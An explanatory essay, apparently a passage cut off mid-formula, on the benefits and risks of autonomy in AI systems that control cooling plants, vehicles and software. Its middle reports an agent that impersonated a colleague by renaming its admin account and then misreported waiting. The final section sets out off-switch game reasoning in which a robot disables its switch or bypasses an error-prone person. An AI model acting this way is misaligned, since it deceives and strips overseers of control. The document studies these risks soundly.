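# Benefits and risks of autonomy in AI systems that control real-world processes

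## What it means for an AI system to control a process

An AI system controls a real-world process when its outputs change something outside the software, for example by opening a valve, braking a car or moving money out of an account. Automatic control is much older than AI, and most automatic control equipment contains no AI. In its 2023 security guide, the US standards agency NIST uses the term "operational technology" for programmable systems that detect or cause direct changes in the physical world, such as industrial control, building automation and transport systems.

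With AI, engineers no longer have to specify in advance what the equipment should do in every situation. The software can learn from data which actions work, or produce a plan from a goal stated in plain language. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. How much freedom to give such a system is a separate choice, which a building's cooling plant illustrates well.

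### The plant and its feedback loop

In a large building, pumps push chilled water through coils while fans blow warm indoor air across them. The water takes up the heat and flows back to the plant, where a chiller, which works much like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water. That water runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat away. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

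Sensors in the plant measure temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. Actuators, such as valves, pump motors and fans, are the parts that move something. A controller uses the sensor readings to adjust the actuators, trying to hold a target value called the setpoint. If the setpoint for chilled water is 42°F and the water leaves at 44°F, the controller runs the chiller harder until the reading comes down. This repeated cycle of measuring and acting is called a feedback loop.

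A plant has control loops in layers. Each machine holds its own setpoint, or target value, and a supervisory controller above them picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. The AI in Luo and colleagues' experiments worked at this upper level. It changed the setpoint for a valve's own controller and never turned the valve directly.

An AI system can control a process only as well as its measurements allow. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensor readings drifted over time and then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. If a sensor reads one degree too high, the controller will hold the water one degree too cold. Missing measurements are worse. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) gives the case of a machine with a light curtain, a beam of light that detects a person reaching in. The same command is safe when the curtain is clear and unsafe when something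 interrupts it. An AI that receives only the words of the command gets identical input in both cases, so it can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

### Three kinds of controller

Most chiller plants run on a program of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations. Engineers write the rules from experience and physics, setting such things as when to start a second chiller and what water temperature to aim for. The same readings always produce the same commands, so an engineer can read the program and work out what it will do. But the plant runs less efficiently than it could, because the best combination of settings depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment, and nobody can write good rules for every combination of these.

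Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with trial and a numerical reward. In Luo and colleagues' controller, a relative of the one Google uses to cool its data centers, the reward is the plant's energy use with a minus sign in front. Every five minutes the software reads 50 values and has to choose 12 settings. It goes about this as follows:

1. It samples about 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the fixed limits on commands.
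2. For each one, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within bounds.
3. It throws out every combination that risks breaking a bound. The test is μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the size of the safety margin and u is the bound.
4. It usually sends the combination with the best energy score, marked down where the networks disagree. Now and then it picks one with an uncertain outcome instead, to learn from the result.

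The last step means that the controller experiments on a live building. It does this because the old data from a plant that has always run on fixed rules contain little about what other settings would have done. The networks also retrain every day on the newest data, so the controller running on Friday differs slightly from the one an engineer checked on Monday.

The third kind of controller is an agent built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. An agent is an AI system that uses tools or equipment to take actions toward a goal, observing the results as it goes. The learned cooling controller and self-driving cars are also agents by this definition, but the language-model version is more general. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes its loop as plan, act, observe and repeat. The model produces the plan as text,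 and surrounding software turns that text into commands and feeds the results back to the model.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) connected agents of this kind to a real air-handling plant in Korea. In one version, the agent received a description of the plant about 45,000 characters long. One task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber to between −24 and −21°C. Joo and Kim did not tell the agent which setpoint to change, so it had to find the right one, change it, read the result and correct itself. This is whole-task completion, which means carrying a task from goal to finished result, including the intermediate steps nobody specified.

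Such an agent can take on a new job with new instructions and tools, without new training. It is also harder to predict than either of the others. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, lose track of long tasks and often misstate how confident they are. The agent's rules are not written out for people to read, as they are in the Sequence of Operations, and its choices are not limited to a fixed menu of 12 settings unless somebody imposes one.

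### Recommending, asking and acting

Suppose the evening air has cooled and the AI predicts that sending colder water back from the tower would save power. The tower would use more electricity, but the chiller would run efficiently enough that the plant as a whole would use less. Luo and colleagues saw their controller make this trade-off. The owner can connect the same AI to the plant in three ways.

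In the first, the AI shows the new setpoint on a screen. A technician perhaps checks that nobody is repairing the tower, then types the number in or ignores it. In the second, the AI prepares the command and the technician presses a button to send it. In the third, the AI sends the command itself, and the technician can watch the readings and use a switch to return the plant to its ordinary rules.

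A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve an action before it takes effect, as in the first two arrangements. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* when nobody is watching, or when anyone watching could not intervene in time. Being on the loop depends on what people do as well as on the design, so a technician who falls asleep in front of the display is out of the loop even if their job is to watch it.

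The third arrangement appeals to owners because having a person approve every decision takes a lot of work and delays each command. A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, and with 12 settings per decision, somebody has to check up to 3,456 values a day. If approval takes ten minutes, the technician is approving a command based on the plant's condition two readings ago.

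One safeguard that makes it easier to let an AI act is a set of operating limits, which define the conditions in which the system may act and the actions it may take. Luo and colleagues' controller had 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the conditions that followed from them. Software can guarantee that it will never send a setpoint below 40°F, for example, but it can only predict that the building will stay comfortable. The limits were also hard to write. A facility manager can recognize when something is wrong, but it is harder to list every such situation in advance, in mathematical form.

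The other safeguard is a fallback state, a safe condition or simpler controller that the process returns to when the AI fails or someone switches it off. For the cooling plant, this is the Sequence of Operations, which was already running the building well when the AI was installed. This makes an AI failure easier to recover from in the cooling plant than in a car in the fast lane, which has no equivalent fallback because stopping there is also dangerous.

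### Automating part of the job

The sensors and the predictions work the same way in all three arrangements, which differ only in who or what does the last part of the job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made this kind of division the basis of a framework that engineers still use. It splits a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying the decision out.

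Before that, the usual measure was a single ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At a low level the computer offers a set of alternatives, and near the top it informs the human only if asked. With the four stages, a system can be at different levels for different stages. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes an extreme case, a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual behavior during a session. Its designers put it at level 10 for acquiring and analyzing information and at level 1 for deciding and acting. The coach works out what the behavior means and what to ask next.

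The split matters because the harm an error does depends on the stage at which it occurs. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automated sensing and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when only 70% reliable. The value of automating decisions and actions depends more heavily on people trusting the machine to the right degree. This seems right for the cooling plant, where a technician can question a doubtful forecast before acting on it, but may see a doubtful command only after it has changed the water temperature. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, so they judged a design first by its effects on the operator's workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill.

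Ben Shneiderman objects to the ladder for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design can have a lot of both. The cooling plant partly supports his argument. Staff who set tight operating limits and keep a working switch have a great deal of control, even if the AI makes all 288 decisions. But they don't control the individual commands, so a bad command within the limits goes through.

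### Capability, autonomy, authority and action space

Four different properties tend to run together in discussions of what an AI system "can do":

- **Capability** is what the system is able to do well.
- **Autonomy** is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person's involvement.
- **Authority** is what it is permitted to do.
- **Action space** is everything it can reach and change through its tools, permissions and equipment.

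Capability and autonomy can vary independently. A household thermostat has very little capability but almost complete autonomy. Developers can also require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a design decision rather than something that increases automatically as models improve.

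Autonomy and action space are also separate. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, shows them on a grid with an example software agent in each corner. One agent has more autonomy but a smaller action space than another. It can search and read any file to diagnose faults without asking for approval, but it cannot change files. The other agent can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

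An AI system's autonomy does not by itself determine how much harm it can do. A fully autonomous system that only reads a cooling plant's meters cannot overheat a room, though it could still leak data if it has an outside connection. An assistant that drafts bank transfers for a manager to approve has little autonomy, but it can still contribute to emptying an account if the manager approves a transfer carelessly.

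Authority and action space are worth distinguishing because they often differ in practice, although IMDA treats them as the same thing. Suppose an agent has a login that gives it access to every control in a building, and a written instruction to change only the chilled-water setpoint. It is authorized to change one setting but able to change all of them, and its only restriction is an instruction that the model may misread. IMDA advises enforcing human approval in the surrounding system where possible, because instructions in a prompt can be bypassed or "forgotten".

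Joo and Kim closed the gap with a separate software layer that screened every command from their agent. It checked whether the setpoint was on the permitted list for that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed something, and whether the change was too big or too soon after the last one. The agent could request any change, but only those that passed these checks reached the plant.

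### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They define five levels, each named after the user's role. Carried over to the cooling plant, the roles look roughly like this:

| Level and role | Who does the work | What the user can do | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and acts; the agent helps on request | Everything | A technician runs the plant and asks for a forecast |
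| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act | Edit the plan, take over any task | The AI handles the chillers and the technician the towers |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice | Give feedback, pause, request changes | The AI asks whether tonight's event will fill the hall |
| 4. Approver | The agent acts, and stops only when blocked or before a consequential step | Approve, refuse, supply passwords | The AI adjusts setpoints alone but asks before shutting down a chiller |
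| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs, press the off-switch | The AI runs the plant |

The line between consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) is the least obvious. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of AI. At level 3 the agent asks what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks only for a yes or no. The user makes the final decision at both levels, but at level 4 a busy or bored user can say yes without thinking. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem.

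The word "approver" can mislead here, because a technician who approves every setpoint change gives the AI much less autonomy than it has at level 4, where it takes most actions without asking.

An agent's level does not measure how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent needs just one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the risks are similar. Their proposed test also fits awkwardly with their main claim, that autonomy is separate from capability. They would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, add human involvement until it reaches a passing score, and assign a level based on how much help it needed. An agent that passes alone is level 5, which makes this look a lot like a test of capability.

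### Payments, databases and services

NIST's definition of operational technology covers only systems that interact with the physical world, which is too narrow for judging autonomy. An agent that updates a customer database or makes a payment, two of IMDA's examples, also changes something that people outside the computer rely on. If it deletes a pharmacy's order records, patients may go without medicine even though no machine has moved. Like a physical controller, the agent reads the state of the system, acts, and reads the state again, but it acts through software permissions rather than valves and reads data such as account balances rather than temperatures.

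The important boundary is between live systems and sandboxes, which are closed test environments where actions have no effect on anything outside. If an agent wrecks a copy of a database in a sandbox, someone loses a few minutes, but the same commands run on the live database can halt a business's operations.

Errors can take effect faster in digital systems than in industrial plants. Water takes time to warm up, so a technician has a chance to notice a problem. A payment can go through in a second, and a wrong entry can spread to other systems before anyone checks it. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one made-up stock figure leads to orders at later steps that are far too large or too small.

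### How bad, how likely, and whether it can be undone

An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone with an acceptable amount of time and money. Almost anything can be reversed with enough of both. A meeting scheduled for the wrong day is easy to move, but an email to a customer cannot be unsent, and a signed contract creates obligations that remain even after someone corrects the database.

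In a physical plant, it helps to distinguish a command from its effect, because the effect can take much longer to reverse. A technician can restore an old setpoint in seconds, but Joo and Kim's test chamber responded to such changes with a time constant of about three hours. Restoring the setpoint cannot undo some effects at all, such as the split tubes that can result when water freezes inside a chiller.

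Expected loss is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms. In an invented example, one night of automatic cooling carries a 1 in 100 chance of stuffy offices, which would cost $2,000 in complaints and lost work, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure that would cost $10 million. The stuffy offices add $20 to the expected loss and the failure adds $100, so the rare failure makes up most of the total even though the plant could run for decades without one.

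Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses. It is the hardest kind of risk to learn about from experience, because a system with serious tail risk can have the same clean record for years as a system with none.

IMDA sorts the causes of risk in a similar way. It lists autonomy among the factors that make a failure more likely, and write access and irreversibility among those that make a failure worse. This is a useful starting point, but autonomy belongs on both lists, because a system that acts without waiting for anyone can also do more damage before a person notices.

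The most extreme tail risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. It can happen passively, through neglect. If the technicians who knew how to run the cooling plant by hand have retired and nobody has tested the switch in years, people have lost control of the building's cooling even though the AI has done nothing unusual. Loss of control is active when the system resists, for example by disabling the switch or hiding what it is doing from the people who might use the switch.

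## Why the same freedom brings both the benefit and the danger

The case for letting an AI system act by itself and the case for worrying about it start from the same facts. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, argue this step by step in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). One of their main examples is a driverless taxi.

### The argument for autonomy

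Getting a result requires finding the steps that lead to it, and a user often can't list these in advance. A taxi passenger, for example, names a destination. Nobody would use the taxi if they also had to specify every lane change, and they couldn't do it anyway because they don't know what the other drivers will do.

Some decisions also must be made too quickly for the system to consult anyone. At 30 mph a car covers 44 feet a second, so if a remote operator needs two seconds to look at a screen and decide, the car travels 88 feet before it starts to brake. In such cases autonomy is a safety feature. Chai and Railton accept that moment-to-moment safety can depend on the capacity for independent decisions.

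Their remaining premise is that acting produces knowledge. An agent predicts a result, acts, and can correct its picture of the world if the result is different. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and, according to its developers, got better as they removed human input. But learning by acting is harder to defend outside games. Losing a game of chess does no harm, whereas Luo and colleagues' cooling controller had to run its experiments on a building in use. Developers can train some systems in simulators first, but Chai and Railton say that transferring skills from a simulator to the physical world remains a significant challenge.

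They conclude that the taxi needs considerable autonomy, and that this autonomy reduces human control and oversight. The second conclusion follows almost by definition, because when the taxi brakes on its own, nobody has checked the decision to brake.

### What a system gains from handling the whole task

Information is lost when a task is handed over, and a system that does the whole task itself has fewer handovers. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 10 of them, the managing agent had garbled the task or replaced it with a different one when passing it to its team, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

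The system can also make finer and more frequent adjustments than a technician would by hand overnight. It can make trade-offs across the whole task, as the cooling controller did between the tower and the chiller. A technician responsible only for the tower has no reason to run its fans harder to reduce the chiller's load.

Step-by-step approval can spoil this last gain even when the reviewer is careful. If a technician accepts the change to the tower but refuses the matching change to the chiller, the plant may use more power than it would with neither change.

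### How each gain removes a safeguard

People can't review a step in advance if they can't specify it in advance. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Probably nobody would have thought to write a rule against this beforehand.

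A person with an off-switch can stop a system's next action, but if the system acts faster than they can read, they learn about each action only after it has taken effect, when it is too late to intervene.

Broad access lets an error affect more equipment. The controller can balance the tower against the chiller only because it controls both, so one bad temperature reading can now disrupt both. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly concluded from a workshop on AI agents that the ability to pursue complex goals without human intervention could lead to more serious accidents.

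Many copies of one system can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their cooling on any given day. If they fail independently, about one building fails per day and the repair crews cope. If all 1,000 run the same software and fail only through a shared flaw, the average is still one failure per day, but the tail risk is far worse because all the buildings fail on the same day, roughly once every three years.

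Copies of the same model are also poor at checking each other. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites an experiment in which three different monitoring models outperformed three copies of one model by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing.

### How small errors add up

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

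| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). If p is the success rate per step, the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate s is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. They read this optimistically, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which looks small on a test of single steps, lets a system handle tasks ten times as long.

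The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the system never recovers from an error. If the system instead notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the rate of lasting errors per step drops from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99% and r at 90%, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

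The formula works the same way whoever catches the errors. A person who approves each step and spots 90% of the mistakes also raises the success rate to 90%. If the owner gives the system more autonomy by removing that person, the rate falls back to 37% unless the system can catch its own mistakes.

Irreversible actions limit how much later repair can help. If one error in five cannot be undone, a system that detects every error afterwards still completes the 100 steps only about 82% of the time. Requiring approval before an action can prevent these errors too.

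### Whether real agents follow the formula

Real agents can do worse or better than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a dictionary assigning numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per step, a model would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, so the errors weren't independent. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. In 2025, the best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

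Long agent runs fail faster than a constant error rate predicts, so the steps themselves must get harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found this in four experiments on two reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that long runs fail faster because agents can rarely detect and reverse early mistakes, but this doesn't quite explain the gap, since the constant-rate prediction already assumes no recovery.

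Other evidence seemed to show the opposite. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. He withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task continues. Zhao objects that the data can't show this. If some tasks are hard and others easy, the successes on very long tasks come mostly from the easy kind, so the overall failure rate falls even if it doesn't fall within any single task.

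The disagreement matters because anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs to know which tasks it will complete 99 times in 100. If an agent completes half of its ten-hour tasks and its failure rate is constant, it reaches 99% on tasks of about nine minutes. If its failure rate declines in the way Hamilton found typical of AI agents, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain". Results from one field also may not carry over to another. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that act through a body can break down after a few steps, when web agents are still robust.

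Agents seem to recover from mistakes better when they get a clear sign that something went wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when no error prompted them. Ten of the setups completed all three steps of a farming loop, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

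Wang and colleagues found something similar in their failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs, and no human checked its labels. Because the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued, it is good evidence of how agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often they recover.

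Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. They think outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophically derailed. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. For someone running a real process, this is worse than steady small errors, because a string of good runs is little help in predicting the next one.

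### Perrow's normal accidents

Long before AI agents existed, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally that efficiency and danger come together. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that two properties make a system prone to accidents nobody can foresee. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not expect. The other is tight coupling, which means there is so little slack or delay between parts that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

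At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together, any one of which the operators could have handled easily. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

Designers often accept both properties for the sake of efficiency. A chemical plant saves energy by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but a problem in one stage can then affect the other. An AI controller that balances a cooling tower against a chiller creates a similar link. An office agent with access to email, a customer database and a payment system also links systems that only people used to connect.

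Perrow also described a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But if the system is also complex, it needs local control, because only the people near the equipment can make sense of odd small failures. An AI controller might ease this dilemma, since it can read every sensor and act on every machine. However, these accidents come from combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, and a learned controller is unlikely to have data on those.

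Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the systems with the most catastrophic potential. Similarly, some researchers now oppose building fully autonomous AI agents.

### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers answered Perrow by studying organizations that do dangerous work with few disasters, among them two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. In *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from this school, Karl Weick is quoted as recalling that Perrow's proposal "encouraged counterpoint". The school credits these organizations' records to four habits:

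- They agree on safety as a goal alongside performance.
- They combine central direction with local decisions.
- They learn from near misses.
- They keep plenty of backups.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the theory's examples don't contradict Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The high-reliability researchers also wrote that staff in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to say of people supervising an AI controller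 that retrains itself every night.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He was right that backups can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts, and Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the basic goals. The owner gives up some efficiency or extra function. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

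### When a limit is free and when it removes the value

For AI, this suggests that the benefit and danger of autonomy can be partly separated. The benefit comes from letting an agent choose its steps, which it can do without access to everything. Some limits don't reduce that benefit because they only block actions the task never needed. The agent looking for Alex Turner had to send a message, copy some code and start a server, but it did not need an administrator's power to rename accounts. Without that power it might still have failed, but it would not have changed the company's records.

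Wang and colleagues judged that task rules fixed at the start, including limits on scope, could have caught the problem in 67% of their 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35. In the other runs, it would often have failed because the agent would have repeated the bad plan. They made these judgments by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

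Other limits remove the benefit of autonomy altogether. A self-driving taxi that has to ask before braking is more dangerous than one that can brake on its own. A learning controller that may never try an unfamiliar setting can't find out whether that setting is better. Developers of AI agents face a milder version of this problem when they decide how often an agent should stop and ask.

It can help to divide a task into pieces small enough to check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing such a long task without mistakes by using the smallest possible pieces. But somebody has to be able to divide the task this way. If people can list all the steps beforehand, there is little need to let the system choose them. The method is much harder to apply when they can't, as with the taxi.

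For cases like the taxi, Chai and Railton want the system to be able to recognize danger and restrain itself, as a child gradually learns to behave without a parent in the room. They would also keep outside constraints, but they don't think any fixed set of rules is enough. But it is far easier for an owner to test whether a software limit blocks a command than whether a system has good judgment. Chai and Railton also acknowledge that the comparison with children is imperfect, because evolution gave humans social instincts and AI agents are trained from scratch.

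## Calculating when a system should act, ask or refrain

Even within tight limits, an owner has to decide which actions the system may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it should not take at all. The usual advice from decision theory is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is like expected loss but counts benefits as well as harms.

### A model with five numbers

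Suppose an agent's action is right with probability p, in which case it is worth B dollars. If it is wrong, the error costs L. A person can review the action first, which costs c and catches a share d of the errors, and a caught error does no harm. On average, the three options are worth:

- **Act alone:** pB − (1 − p)L
- **Ask first:** pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c
- **Refrain:** 0

The benefit of an action is the same whether or not anyone reviews it, so it doesn't affect the choice between acting alone and asking for review. Acting alone is better when the average loss a reviewer would prevent is smaller than the cost of the review, or (1 − p)dL < c, where p is the probability that the agent is right, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a review. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and a review costs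 $5, acting alone is better when an error would cost less than about $833.

The benefit, B, matters when deciding whether to act at all. If an error would cost $1 million, human review lowers the expected loss per action from $10,000 to $4,000. With the $5 cost of review included, the action is worth taking only if B is above about $4,045. Below that, the agent should refrain, even with 99% accuracy and human review.

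For an action worth $50, the same numbers give:

| Cost of an error | Act alone | Ask first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $48.50 | $44.10 | Act |
| $5,000 | −$0.50 | $24.50 | Ask |
| $20,000 | −$150.50 | −$35.50 | Refrain |

Asking is best when an error costs between $833 and $11,125. If the action is worth less than about $8.42, asking is never best, because whenever an error is costly enough to justify a review, the action isn't worth taking.

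An average success rate can hide the actions that need review. Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time on ten actions out of eleven and 90% of the time on the other one, for an average of 99%. An error costs $500, and a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors. At the average error rate, a review prevents only $3 of expected loss, so no action seems worth reviewing. But reviewing the hard action prevents $30 of expected loss. The owner therefore needs to know when the agent is likely to be wrong, but the confidence that language models report is often inaccurate.

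The model also leaves out reviewers who block good actions. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of correct actions worth $50 each, review costs about $2.48 more per action, and the agent should act without review when a mistake would cost up to about $1,246. The calculation should also account for delay. A taxi moving at 30 mph travels 88 feet while it waits two seconds for permission to brake.

Owners can also change these numbers. If a backup means that a lost database takes only an hour to restore, L might drop from $1 million to a few hundred dollars, and the agent can then act alone. A backup is often a better use of money than a reviewer, especially since d depends on how well people supervise machines that are usually right.

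### Thresholds for acting and asking

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied the same reasoning to a much smaller decision. His program at Microsoft, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: acting when the user wants it, acting when the user doesn't, and staying idle in each case. Acting and staying idle are equally good when the probability that the user wants the action equals a threshold p*, which is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. In the model above this is L/(L + B), so an agent whose errors do 99 times as much harm as its successes do good should act alone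 only if it is at least 99% likely to be right.

A system that can ask the user before acting has two probability thresholds instead of one. In an invented example, a program decides whether to open the user's calendar. Opening it scores 1 if the user wants it open and 0 if not. Staying idle scores 0.4 if the user wants it open and 1 if not. Asking scores 0.9 if the user wants it open and 0.8 if not. To get the highest expected score, the program should stay idle when the probability that the user wants the calendar open is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and open the calendar when it is above 89%.

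These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not find an exact date in the message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

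LookOut's question was easy to answer, because people usually know whether they want to schedule a meeting. A technician asked whether a database command is safe may not know, so asking removes less of the uncertainty. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, since the user could close the window.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sometimes the choice is whether a person or a machine should do the job. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for making this choice when the job is detecting failures. Applying it requires knowing how often failures happen, how often the person and the machine each miss real failures and raise false alarms, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

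The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a missed chiller failure costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $500. With invented error rates, the expected costs per hour are:

| Who watches | Failures missed | False alarms | Cost if 1 hour in 1,000 has a failure | Cost if 1 hour in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 20% | 0.1% | $10.50 | $1.50 |
| Automatic detector | 2% | 1% | $6.00 | $5.10 |

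The same detector is better than the same technician in an unreliable plant and worse in a reliable one, because when failures are rare, nearly all the losses from using the detector come from false alarms.

A designer who makes this choice once and for all also assumes that error rates stay the same. Inagaki (2003) notes in *Adaptive Automation* that operators get tired and run short of time, so the designer has to decide who does what and when. Even the right moment to inform someone can change. If an airliner's engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, because distracting the pilots earlier could be worse than the delay.

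Inagaki also describes a case where the machine probably should have acted without asking. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb after a ground-proximity warning but forgot that the speed brake was still extended, and the plane crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. Pilots have little apparent reason to want maximum thrust and the speed brake together, so retracting it would almost certainly have been right, and the pilots had no time to answer a question.

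### The off-switch game

So far the owner has been doing the calculation. An agent that calculates for itself might conclude that it does better by not asking, since the person could refuse. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when this happens, using a game between a robot and a person. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off-switch.
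- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

The robot aims to benefit the person, but it doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to her. If the action goes ahead, both get that value, which may be negative. If the robot is off, both get zero.

The main result is that waiting is never worse for the robot if the person is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth $100 to her and a 10% chance that it costs her $500. Acting immediately is worth $40 on average, while waiting is worth $90 because she would block the action if it were harmful.

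This result depends heavily on how often she is wrong. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time in either case, waiting is worth only $34, and a robot whose only goal is her welfare should bypass her. In this example, the switch is safe as long as she is wrong less than about 36% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

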